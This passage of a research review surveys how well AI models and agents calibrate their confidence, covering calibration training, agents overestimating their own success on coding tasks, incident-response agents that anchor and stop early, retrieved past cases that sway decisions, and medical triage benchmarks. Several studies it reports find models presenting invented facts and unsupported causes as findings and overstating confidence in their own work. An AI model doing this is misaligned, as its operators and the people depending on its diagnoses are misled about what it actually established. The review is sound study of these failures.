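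| Jenane and colleagues | Disagreement among repeated answers | 0.42 → 0.07 | 0.32 → 0.03 |
| Finlay and colleagues, smaller model | Brier score, before and after reasoning | 0.21 → 0.03 | Science: 0.42 → 0.09; SimpleQA: 0.72 → 0.30 |

Every method worked well in the field used for training, but results in the new field ranged from no improvement to almost perfect calibration.

One likely reason for the failures is that a model learns how often it is right in one field and states similar confidence in others. The model that Ni and colleagues trained with the combined reward was right on 54% of mathematics problems and stated 60% confidence on average. On factual questions, it was right only 31% of the time but stated 62% confidence. An agent that has practiced on common outages, where its first diagnosis is usually right, could be similarly overconfident about a new kind of failure.

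The companion network avoided this problem. It reads the model's internal state as the model answers and produces its own estimate. However, it doesn't change the model's stated confidence, and only people with access to the model's internals can use it. Sarfati and colleagues similarly found that estimates drawn from their forecaster's internal state had about half the calibration error of its stated probabilities.

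Calibration and discrimination can also carry over separately. In the smaller model that Finlay and colleagues trained, calibration on science questions improved greatly, but discrimination, the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one, stayed at about 58%. With the Brier score, Jenane and colleagues found the reverse on mathematics, where discrimination rose from 54% to 67% but calibration did not improve. In an outage, the first model would express modest confidence in every diagnosis without indicating which one to doubt, while the second would rank its diagnoses better but still overstate its confidence in them.

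Finlay and colleagues also showed that the timing of a model's confidence estimate matters. Before reasoning, a model can only judge how likely it is to solve this kind of problem, while afterwards it can judge its particular answer. They graded the early estimate against the share of attempts that succeeded, and the late one against whether that attempt was right. When they swapped the two grading methods, calibration error in the new fields rose in every comparison, for example from 0.025 to 0.143 on science questions for the larger model. An agent on call likewise has to judge both whether it can handle an incident and whether its current diagnosis is right.

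Smaller experiments had mixed results. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), corrections fitted on school mathematics improved calibration on a harder set, but corrections fitted on the harder set generally worsened calibration on school mathematics. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), the best method of training confidence on trivia lost its advantage on biomedical questions. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports no consistent benefit from moving a confidence estimator between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

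*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) reports, more encouragingly, that corrections fitted on any one of three sets of questions also helped on the other two. The most reliable signal was how much a model's answers to the same question differed in meaning over several attempts. The more successful method of Jenane and colleagues also relies on disagreement, so this signal seems to carry over relatively well.

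Disagreement between attempts is a limited guide to uncertainty in an emergency, because attempts that all lack the same decisive fact may all agree on the wrong cause. Even on factual questions, Ni and colleagues found that agreement among ten answers ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well but overstated how likely the answers were to be correct, with a calibration error of 0.32.

### Why some models guess more than others

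Most tests don't penalize wrong answers, which encourages models to guess. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, therefore built a test that penalizes wrong answers, with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The firm measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than declining to answer, when it doesn't get a question right.

This guessing rate can differ greatly even between models from one company. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for the later GPT-6 Astra, which was no less accurate.

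The two models probably learned from many of the same texts, though we can't be sure because OpenAI doesn't publish its training data. If they did, such a large difference suggests that later training matters at least as much as the text. A low guessing rate also doesn't show good calibration, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

Finlay and colleagues provide firmer evidence because they trained the same model on the same problems with different rewards. On science questions, the larger model's calibration error started at 0.25. Training that rewarded only correct answers raised it to 0.40, while training that also rewarded truthful confidence lowered it to 0.03. The pretraining text was identical in all three cases, so post-training can outweigh what a model learned about confidence from that text, at least for answering questions.

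Overconfidence can also come from training unrelated to crisis histories. Many developers reward agents only for success, and after such training the larger model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. This training can also improve calibration. In the tests by Ni and colleagues, training for right answers left stated confidence on mathematics at about 97% but raised accuracy from 47% to 60%, so the gap between them narrowed. Still, if an agent is overconfident in an outage, we can't assume that postmortems are the cause.

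### Agents that predict their own success

Answering a question takes one step, but an agent may need dozens to complete a task. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, point out that early mistakes spread to later steps and that tools can fail or return bad data. If each of ten steps independently has a 95% chance of going right, the whole task has about a 60% chance. An agent can therefore be well calibrated about every step and still badly overestimate its chance of completing the task.

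Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 programming tasks. Another copy of each model estimated the chance of success, either before the attempt or after inspecting the finished code. The last two columns show how often a task that succeeded had a higher estimate than one that failed.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after inspection | Correct ranking, before | Correct ranking, after |
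|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 62% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 53% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 64% | 55% |

All three models were heavily overconfident. Their estimates from before the attempt tended to distinguish successes from failures better than their later ones, even though the models had less information at that point. The difference was in the same direction for all three models, but none of the differences is statistically significant. Early estimates could still be very high, and Gemini's averaged 99%.

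Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible piece of finished code draws attention away from how difficult the task was. In one case, a model gave a 45% chance of success because it lacked an outside reference for a technical setting. After seeing the finished code, it gave 82%, but the code failed. This isn't hindsight bias, because the model didn't know the outcome, but a tidy postmortem might have a similar effect.

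The researchers also asked for estimates of the chance of success during the work. Claude's fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but the drop was slightly larger in attempts that succeeded than in those that failed. Someone who used these estimates to decide when to take over from the agent would have stopped good attempts along with bad ones.

Asking the reviewing model to look for bugs reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, this lowered the estimates for good and bad code by about the same amount, which a simple correction could also do. Second opinions from other models helped little. Before the attempts, all three models made the same prediction for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the exact figures are out of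 date.

Training can reduce this overconfidence. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a small model play a text game with household tasks and, at every step, estimate its chance of eventually succeeding. Hathidara trained the model by scoring each estimate against the outcome of the attempt, using variants of the Brier score. The calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent solved about as many tasks as before.

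Much of this improvement came from learning that failure was common. The agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the 6% of all steps that belonged to successful attempts. But the agent also got better at distinguishing steps that led to success from those that didn't. Among the 10% of early steps where it was most confident, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

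The gain came from recognizing which tasks were too hard, often at the first step. The agent did not get better at telling a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same task. In a second game it did improve at this early on, but the advantage disappeared when Hathidara measured whole attempts. An agent that recognizes when a task is too hard could hand an unfamiliar outage to an engineer straight away. But it needs to tell good attempts from bad ones to notice that its own repair is making matters worse, and the evidence for that ability is much weaker.

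Zhang, Xiong and Wu left the agent unchanged and instead trained a simple statistical model on 48 features of each run, such as how the agent's confidence in its words changed from step to step. The model reduced calibration error from 0.66 to 0.03 on a set of very hard exam questions. A few hundred completed runs were enough to train it, and they report that it also works on some tasks outside its training data.

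### What an emergency adds

Quiz questions and coding tasks differ from emergencies in ways that make good transfer less likely. The facts in a quiz don't change while the model works on an answer, and most scoring counts only the final answer. In an outage, 60% confidence in the right cause at minute 12 may be more useful than 95% at minute 40. Hathidara's method is closer to what an emergency requires because it also grades early statements, but nothing in a household game gets worse while the agent delays.

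Early reports in an emergency also conflict, and some are wrong. An experiment by Sarfati and colleagues suggests that practice at forecasting is not ideal preparation for this, because a model can learn to use evidence without learning to question it. They added one misleading article, written by another model, to the news supplied with each of 489 questions. The forecasting model adopted the false evidence in about 84% of cases and treated any plausible article as strong evidence, regardless of its quality. It mentioned the article but resisted it in only about 15%. Trusting articles would have been a good strategy in training if nearly all of them were genuine. Larger models may be harder to fool.

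A coding agent can usually undo a change, and a game can be restarted after a failure, but someone who shuts down a hospital's network or orders an evacuation can't start over. A scoring rule penalizes the same error in a probability equally whether the stakes are a slow web page or a lost database. Even a well-calibrated agent therefore needs separate instruction about which mistakes it must not risk.

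Decisive action can also hide the answer needed for grading. If a team rolls back a release and payments recover, the release may have been at fault, or the payment provider may have recovered at the same time. If a town evacuates and the dam holds, the warning may still have been right. Mathematics problems don't have this difficulty, and forecasters mostly avoid it because their forecasts rarely change the events they predict.

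Developers can partly make up for weak transfer in common emergencies. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), which studies when a model should decline to answer, concludes that setting reliable limits in a new field requires graded examples from that field. A company with hundreds of alarms a month can collect these by recording the agent's confidence at each alarm and checking it against what engineers later establish. Developers can't do this for a new epidemic or a war between major powers, so the agent has to rely on confidence learned elsewhere, and its training gives little indication of how often it will be wrong.

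## Does live information supplied at deployment correct what training taught?

Research on computer outages, where live data are unusually plentiful, suggests that such data only partly resolve the worry about hindsight. An agent on call can examine the failing system, so it doesn't have to rely on what its training text contains about past outages, and defenders of current practice often treat this as a complete answer. Live data do give a model facts it lacks, and stronger models diagnose many faults with them. But agents also miss decisive data that one more query would have returned, and they often stop at the first plausible answer.

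### What an agent on call can see

An agent usually learns of an outage from a set of alerts, backed by logs, metrics and traces. Logs are messages that programs write as they run, metrics are measurements over time, such as connection counts, and traces follow a single request through the services that handle it. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026), a review of 145 papers, reports that engineers rarely rely on logs alone. They also consult past incidents, code, configuration settings and runbooks, which are written instructions for known problems. The most useful log messages are often rare or buried among routine ones. Scaffolding can give an agent all of this, along with a map of which services depend on which and tools for querying them.

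Live readings can mislead an agent that doesn't know what is normal. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) examined 136 incidents in the Bank dataset. The faulty component was among those with abnormal readings in 99% of cases, but it had the most abnormal reading in only 8%. Two other components showed long delays in 97–98% of the periods when nothing was wrong. The paper recommends telling the model how often each signal looks abnormal when there is no fault. Engineers learn this from false alarms, but an agent can't work it out from one incident's readings.

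### One diagnosis, step by step

Many agents work in a loop. The model writes down its reasoning, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats these steps until it gives an answer. A good diagnosis in the ticket shop might go like this.

| Leading suspicion | What the agent requests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The 08:50 release | Payment failures for each minute since 08:30 | Failures began at 09:10 |
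| The payment provider | Time that each payment spends in each service | Most of the delay comes before the payment reaches the provider |
| The database | Number of connections and what they are waiting for | Near the limit, mostly waiting for the orders table |
| A job that is blocking the orders table | Jobs running on the database | A scheduled report has locked the table since 09:10 |

The alert fits several causes, so the model has to supply the initial hypothesis. A model trained on many postmortems about faulty releases will probably start with the release. This does little harm here, because the first result already counts against that hypothesis.

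A habit does more harm when it determines what the agent asks for. The agent could have asked for a list of changes in the release instead of the timing of the failures. Most releases contain some change that might affect payments, so the list would probably have strengthened a wrong suspicion.

The agent also has to decide when to stop investigating. After the third result, it could report an overloaded database and recommend a higher connection limit, which would leave the lock in place. The imitation gap makes this mistake more likely, because an agent that copies writers who already knew the cause has seen few examples of continuing to search.

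### What fresh news adds to a forecast

In forecasting, new information can make up for a knowledge cutoff. When Chandak and colleagues added extracts from recent news to each question, accuracy rose by 9–18% across models of different sizes and from different companies. The extracts helped even though the articles were published at least a month before each question was due to be settled. The gains leveled off after five extracts.

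In that experiment, however, a search program chose the extracts, so the models didn't have to decide what to look for or when they had seen enough. Those are the decisions that habits from training could distort.

### 48,000 simulated failures

Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, tested agents that had to make those decisions. They simplified the task so that the results would depend mainly on the models' reasoning. Each incident had a single fault, a program had already turned the raw data into alerts, and the tools returned simple facts about the system. The faults came from two test systems, with 24 and 60 components.

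The researchers ran 48,000 simulations with six open models of 3 to 104 billion parameters, using three workflows. In the first, the model received all the alerts and the full dependency map and answered at once. In the second, it worked in the loop described above. In the third, it wrote a plan and revised it as results came in. Every answer had to list three possible causes in order of likelihood.

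Being able to query the system made little difference. The best model overall, Qwen 3 32B, ranked the right component and type of fault first in 31% of runs on the smaller system when it answered at once, and in 29% when it used the loop. On the larger system, the figures were 1.9% and 3.5%. One of the smaller models, Qwen 3 4B, explored the map in only 23.4% of its runs with the loop, compared with an average of about 94.5% for the other models, so the map couldn't correct its answers in the rest of those runs.

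The models often diagnosed faults more accurately when the researchers withheld trace-based alerts, because with those alerts they concentrated on calls between services and overlooked other connections, such as two services running on the same machine. But withholding metrics typically reduced accuracy in locating the fault by 7 to 15 percentage points.

Riddell and colleagues had GPT-5 check 3,073 records of the models' work for 16 kinds of reasoning failure. The average record contained about five. Two kinds closely resemble the errors that critics of hindsight-heavy text expect. In anchoring, the model settles on one cause early and neglects the alternatives. In failure to update, it keeps a claim that later evidence contradicts. No category specifically covers stopping early, but the closest are relying on evidence too weak to support the diagnosis and selecting evidence arbitrarily.

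The most common group of failures included weak evidence, invented evidence and unsupported claims about causes. Anchoring was more common in Llama 3.2 and Command R+ than in the Qwen models. Failure to update also varied widely between models.

Anchoring, failure to update, arbitrary selection of evidence and going in circles were the clearest signs of a wrong answer. When one of them was present, the share of correct answers was at least 15 percentage points lower, and a correct answer was at least 45% less likely. Weak evidence did not predict wrong answers. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to models having to name three causes, since a model confident in one often added two poorly supported ones to complete the list.

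These are correlations, and a confusing incident could cause both anchoring and a wrong answer. The study also doesn't show where the anchoring came from. A model can fixate on a cause because it resembles a famous outage or because it was the first one the model wrote down.

### Invented causes for thin reports

In the first minutes of an outage, an agent may have little more than a short description of the symptoms. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed sentences that revealed the cause or the repair, then asked models to name both from each report's title and a summary.

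The researchers manually checked 375 of the causes that GPT-4.1 and two open models proposed. Only 99 (26.4%) were right, and seven of those were precise. Of the 276 wrong answers, 84 contained invented facts and 73 used faulty reasoning. The models declined to name a cause in only 16 cases.

A low success rate is understandable, because many summaries don't contain enough information to identify the cause. The only information in one summary is that Gmail delivered email late around the world on April 27, 2022. Nobody could have established from this that the cause was a change to Gmail's traffic management settings. The models' mistake was to present a specific cause as a finding instead of listing common causes. Tran and colleagues graded the causes but not the models' confidence in them, so the study suggests that the models were overconfident but doesn't measure it.

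Giving GPT-4.1 the five most similar past incidents only slightly improved its explanations of what caused new ones. On a 100-point scale of similarity to the official explanation, its score rose from 81.7 to 82.4 for Azure and from 81.0 to 81.1 for Google Cloud. Its suggested repairs improved more, for example from 76.9 to 80.3 for GitHub. But scores on this scale depend partly on familiar wording. One answer that attributed failed file uploads to a "backend service, API, or database" scored well, although the real cause was a configuration change in the system that distributes traffic.

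### Do stronger models use the data better?

Stronger models do much better when they can investigate. In *SREGym* (2026), agents based on leading models diagnosed 38.1% to 72.6% of the faults in live test systems and repaired 40.4% to 78.5%, depending on the agent and model. The best current agents would probably score higher, because companies have since released newer models.

Noise in the test systems led agents to suspect the wrong causes and reduced diagnostic success for every combination of agent and model. But the agents tended to recover by checking their own conclusions, and repair success fell less than diagnostic success. The agent with the best repair rate could undo a failed repair and try again. This is good evidence that live feedback can correct a wrong initial suspicion, at least when the agent can reverse its mistakes.

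Even a capable model still stops investigating too early. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) specifies the evidence needed to establish each fault. On two test systems, GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis in 68% of cases but gathered all the required evidence in only about 40%. When agents reached a diagnosis without that evidence, 73% of the gaps arose because they stopped at a telling error message and didn't trace it to its source. Another 22% arose because they guessed when the evidence still fitted several causes.

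GPT-5 reached the right diagnosis from incomplete evidence in about three cases in ten, so stopping early isn't always a mistake. An engineer who recognizes an error message may also reasonably skip the remaining checks. The shortcut becomes dangerous when a new fault produces a familiar message. A benchmark that counts only correct answers can't distinguish an agent that verified the cause from one that just recognized the message.

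In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) analyzed how agents reached 5,000 diagnoses. Qwen 3.5 Plus made most of them, using nine kinds of scaffolding, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the rest using one of the nine. In successful investigations, the agents used each result to choose the next query. In failed ones, they drifted to unrelated services, repeated shallow queries or left decisive evidence unused. One agent reached the faulty service after about 40 steps but didn't check its metrics. It then went back to the symptom and blamed the service that the fault was disrupting.

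The researchers then added two safeguards, one to tie the agent's claims to evidence and one to verify its conclusions. The share of correct first answers rose by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points in every setup they tested. An agent's failure to use live data can therefore be partly corrected without retraining the model.

Lu and colleagues also found that different models in the same scaffolding had more similar mixes of errors than the same model in different scaffolding. So if an agent stops too early, the design of its scaffolding is at least as plausible a cause as its training text. But models from different companies probably learn from much of the same public text, so they could share a habit that this comparison wouldn't reveal. Riddell and colleagues found that anchoring differed between model families, which suggests that training matters too.

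### Past cases can bring hindsight back

Scaffolding often retrieves reports of similar past incidents. The agent then has live data alongside accounts by people who knew how those incidents ended, so the reports can introduce hindsight even if training did not. Meta tries to limit this risk by giving Diviner only summaries.

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, measured a related effect in requests for refunds, warranty repairs and insurance payments. They chose 65 requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. They showed the model each request with the written policy and three past cases that were near-copies of the request. They varied the past cases' facts and recorded decisions separately.

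In one request, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water in an Airbnb apartment ran out after ten minutes. Without past cases, DeepSeek approved the request three times out of six. It never approved it after seeing three weaker complaints marked as denied, but did so every time when the same complaints were marked as approved.

The table shows average effects in percentage points. The middle column compares past cases marked as approved with the same cases marked as denied. The last column covers cases with no recorded decision and compares those whose facts justified approval with those whose facts justified denial.

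| Model | Effect of recorded approvals on the approval rate | Effect of facts that justified approval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | −23.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | −22.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | −19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | −27.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 (not clearly different from zero) | −12.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 (not clearly different from zero) | −27.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 (not clearly different from zero) | −19.0 |

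Seeing recorded decisions made four of the seven models more likely to make the same decision, but not the largest Claude and GPT models. The facts of the recorded cases pushed all seven the other way, probably by contrast. Having only ten minutes of hot water seems a minor complaint next to an apartment with no water at all. Similarly, a serious outage might look minor beside a report of a catastrophic one. Outcome anchoring would instead lead the agent to expect another catastrophe.

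Warnings only partly reduced the effect of recorded decisions on DeepSeek. Telling it that past decisions might be wrong and that the written rules take precedence reduced the effect from 39.0 to 21.8 points. Telling it not to rely on past decisions at all reduced it to 29.1.

Past decisions had much more effect when the recorded cases closely resembled the request being decided. When the cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect fell to 6.3 points, which could be due to chance. This is a problem for incident response because searches for past incidents are designed to return the closest matches. The most misleading report would be one with almost identical symptoms but a different cause.

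Yao and colleagues also gave the models past cases chosen from a store by keyword search. Reversing every recorded decision in the store moved DeepSeek's approvals 24.9 points towards the wrong decisions, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no clear shift. But even correctly recorded cases lowered these two models' agreement with human judges, by 19.7 and 15.4 points respectively, compared with giving them no past cases. A model that isn't swayed by a past decision can evidently still be distracted by the rest of the case.

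The experiment concerned approvals, not emergencies. A recorded decision also shows what someone chose but not how the choice turned out. The models couldn't request more information, whereas an agent in an outage can test whether the old cause is present. The effect may therefore be much larger or smaller in an emergency, but developers have good reason to test for it.

### A store of cases without endings

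A triage system from a Hong Kong hospital shows that retrieved cases can help when their records don't include hindsight. Triage is the decision about how urgently each arriving patient needs care. Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, gave DeepSeek-V3 relevant sections of the official guidelines and similar cases from a store of 3,000 visits made in 2024. Each stored case contained what the nurse recorded at triage and the urgency category assigned, but no later tests, treatments or outcomes.

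The test covered 236 patients from 2023 and used categories agreed by experienced nurses as the standard. Accuracy rose from 54.2% without retrieval to 80.2% with it. The share of patients rated as too urgent fell from 28.8% to 12.7%, while the share rated as not urgent enough stayed below 2%. But with retrieval, the system recognized only 93.5% of the patients who needed immediate attention, compared with 100% without it. The difference is three patients out of 46, so it could be chance, but these are the most dangerous patients to miss.

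Guidelines alone worked best for the most critical patients, whose danger signs the guidelines describe explicitly. Similar cases helped most in the middle categories, where the right decision is less clear. Using both gave the best overall results.

The store also avoided the selection problem of published postmortems. Wong and Wong drew its cases from ordinary days throughout a year, with only modest extra sampling of rare categories, so most were routine. An equivalent store for the ticket shop would contain logs from a random sample of alarms, including the many that never became incidents, with each log cut off when the engineer had to decide.

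The researchers did not test a version of the store that included outcomes, so we don't know how much omitting them contributed to the result. The recorded categories could also have influenced the model in the way Yao and colleagues found for approvals. If so, the influence mostly helped here, presumably because most of the categories were right.

### Which errors live data can correct

Live data are effective at correcting a wrong initial belief if the agent keeps collecting them. Suppose the agent in the ticket shop runs a series of independent checks, and each result is five times as likely if a locked table is the cause as if it isn't.

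| Initial belief in a locked table | After one check | After two checks | After three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 68% | 91% | 98% |
| 5% | 21% | 57% | 87% |
| 1% | 5% | 20% | 56% |

An agent that starts at 5% instead of 30% needs only one or two more checks to reach roughly the same belief. If training on postmortems only distorted the initial probabilities, it would usually delay the response by a few minutes in a well-monitored computer system.

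The calculation doesn't help if the agent skips the checks. Suppose it acts as soon as it is 90% sure of a cause. If it starts out 95% sure that the release is the cause, it will roll back the release without checking anything. More live data would not change this, but a scaffolding rule requiring a check before any rollback would. The safeguards that Lu and colleagues added work on a similar principle.

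Repeated readings also can't correct an agent that misinterprets them. If the agent mistakes a normal delay for a symptom, it will grow more confident each time it sees the delay. It needs records from periods without a fault, which its developers can supply if they have kept them.

Correction is hardest when the decisive data don't exist yet. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) contrasts software faults in self-driving trucks with faults in cloud systems. Engineers can query a cloud system live and compare its fault with thousands of similar outages. A truck incident leaves a single recording, and the failures are too varied and rare to solve by looking up old ones. Early in an epidemic, a laboratory test may take days or may not have been invented, and models given live war news have to work from reports that nobody can quickly verify. In such cases, an agent has to rely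 much more on expectations from training, and live information does little to correct them until after the first decisions have to be made.

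## How do models perform early in medical emergencies, when little is known?

Medicine offers a fairly direct test of the claim about hindsight. People who write textbooks and journal articles usually know the diagnosis before they write up a case, whereas triage nurses and emergency doctors have to act without it. If models have learned to depend on the tidy information in finished cases, they should do worst at the start, when the record contains only a complaint, a few measurements and a nurse's note.

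Doctors also do worst at the start, because they have less information. A fair test must therefore compare how much accuracy models and doctors lose when the later information is missing. The results of two studies from April 2026 seem to conflict on how well models perform at this stage, largely because success was counted differently in each.

### 76 patients in Boston

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, on the records of 76 randomly selected patients from a Boston emergency department, using each record as it stood at three stages. The preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), lists what each stage contained. The triage records contained basic details such as age, main complaint and vital signs, plus the nurse's note and provisional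 diagnosis. The second stage added the emergency doctor's findings and reasoning, laboratory results and imaging reports. The third added the notes doctors wrote when admitting the patient to a ward or intensive care.

At each stage, the models and two senior doctors read the same text and listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other doctors had already worked out each patient's actual diagnosis from the full record, including follow-up visits. They graded the lists without knowing who or what had produced them, and could rarely guess. The table shows how often a list contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

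| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

o1 and the two doctors all did worst at triage, but o1 had the smallest gap. It scored 14.5 points lower at triage than at admission, compared with 23.6 and 19.7 points for the doctors. A model that depended unusually heavily on late information would have a larger gap than the doctors. However, the admission notes included the treating doctors' own assessment, which any reader could repeat, and this probably helped the two doctors catch up.

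The study is small, with only 76 patients. At triage, o1 beat the better of the two doctors by only nine patients, although the differences at the first two stages were statistically significant. Both doctors were specialists in internal medicine, so emergency doctors might have done better. All the patients were ill enough for the hospital to admit them. Because the sample left out people with minor problems, such as chest pain caused by indigestion, it can't show whether o1 raises too many false alarms.

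The emergency experiment also didn't measure confidence or information gathering. The model received a fixed record and didn't have to decide what to find out next. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, objected to a press release about "emergency room decisions" because the task was to give a second opinion on the diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and note that emergency doctors mostly decide how urgent a case is, what to do immediately and where the patient should go.

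In a separate experiment, o1-preview, an early version of o1, proposed the next tests for 136 published cases. It chose the right test in 87.5% of them and a helpful one in another 11%. But whoever wrote each case knew which test had settled it, and may have selected details that pointed to that test. In Ling's simulation, GPT-5.5 had to request facts one at a time, and many of its requests were useless.

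Memorizing the answers to published cases explains little of o1-preview's success on them. Across 143 cases, its list of possible diagnoses included the right one 79.8% of the time for cases from before its knowledge cutoff and 73.5% of the time for later ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### 29 textbook cases

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*. They tested 21 models on 29 short written cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models included o1 and GPT-4o as well as newer ones such as GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. Each model worked through every case three times, moving in steps from a list of possible diagnoses to tests, a final diagnosis and treatment.

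Most models failed over 80% of the questions that asked for a list of possible diagnoses, but gave the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had the full information, according to TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds*. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow*, also found ChatGPT weakest on the initial list, so the pattern has lasted for several generations of models.

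Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too soon, whereas doctors keep several possibilities open. Critics of hindsight-heavy text would expect something close to this, because a finished case presents one diagnosis as the answer, and a model that learned this pattern might drop the alternatives before anyone had ruled them out.

But the failure rate can't establish that. An answer passed only if it selected every correct option and no incorrect one, so a model that listed too many diagnoses failed just like one that listed too few. No doctors took the test, so we don't know how often they would have failed under the same rule.

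### How one list can pass and fail

Suppose a 60-year-old man arrives with sudden chest pain and breathlessness. A model lists a heart attack, a blood clot in the lung, pneumonia and inflammation around the heart, and the cause turns out to be a clot. In the Boston study, this list would count as a success. If the answer key for a vignette also included a tear in the aorta, the same list would fail and score no better than an empty list.

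Strict scoring lowers scores particularly on questions with many options. If a model has an 80% chance of judging each of eight options correctly, independently of the others, it gets all eight right only 17% of the time. A question about the final diagnosis usually has a single right answer, so strict scoring lowers those scores much less.

Rao and colleagues also report an average accuracy, which evidently gives credit for partly correct answers. On this measure, the initial lists scored about 21 points below the final diagnoses, whereas the gap in failure rates was more than 70 points. Models did worse on the early questions, but most of the gap in failure rates comes from the scoring rule.

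The type of text probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Real emergency records should be harder than vignettes because they are messy, incomplete and still contain irrelevant details. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, models diagnosed the same patients far less accurately from arrival records than from discharge papers. Yet o1 did well on the Boston records and appeared to do badly on the vignettes.

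The two studies also tested different skills. Naming a likely diagnosis is useful, but an emergency doctor also has to keep less likely dangers in mind until a test rules them out. For example, a patient with a tear in the aorta can die if doctors treat him only for a clot. A model could do very well in the Boston study and still leave out such dangers whenever they turned out not to be the cause.

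Brodeur and colleagues checked for this in a small experiment with 18 teaching cases, using only what was known at triage. Half the time, o1-preview listed at least 92% of the diagnoses that doctors considered too dangerous to miss. This was not significantly better than GPT-4, senior doctors or doctors in training. The experiment is the closest either study comes to a fair comparison of how well models and doctors keep considering several possible diagnoses, and it found no sign that the model was worse. But 18 cases are too few to rule out a sizable difference.

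Comparisons between stages can also mislead in the other direction. *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from 25,174 real notes on 3,437 emergency patients. DeepSeek-R1 gave the same urgency rating as the hospital in 61.4% of cases, but matched the exact billing code for the final diagnosis in only 29.6%. This doesn't mean that it reasoned better at the start, because there are only five urgency ratings but thousands of codes.

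### How much should one new fact matter?

Early in an emergency, new facts arrive one at a time, and many of them change nothing. McCoy and colleagues tested how well models recognize such facts with script concordance testing, a method that medical schools developed to examine judgment under uncertainty. They tested four models in a preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, and then ten in *Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning* (*NEJM AI*, 2025).

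Each question describes a patient and a possible diagnosis, then adds a fact. The test-taker, a person or a model, rates how the fact changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, typically from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). For example, if the patient is breathless and the possible diagnosis is a clot in the lung, a long flight the day before makes the clot more likely, while an old knee injury may make no difference.

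Doctors often disagree on such questions, so the scoring can give credit to more than one answer. In the usual method, the most common answer from a panel of experts earns full credit, and other answers earn credit in proportion to how many experts chose them. If six experts answer +1, three answer 0 and one answers +2, then +1 earns 1 point, 0 earns half a point and +2 earns a sixth of a point.

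The test had 750 questions from ten collections, nine of them previously unreleased, which makes memorized answers unlikely. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 doctors in training and 300 senior doctors. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* gives these scores from the journal version.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8% |
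| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

The best models matched or exceeded the students on several of the exams but didn't reach the level of senior doctors. They chose the extreme ratings too frequently and often treated a new fact as significant when it should have changed nothing. Models trained to reason at length were especially likely to give extreme ratings, although one of them, o3, also had the highest score.

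McCoy and colleagues call this overconfidence, but it differs from the kind that a Brier score measures. The models overstated how much one fact should change the likelihood of a diagnosis, without stating the likelihood itself. A model that repeatedly made this error could swing between diagnoses, becoming too sure of each in turn.

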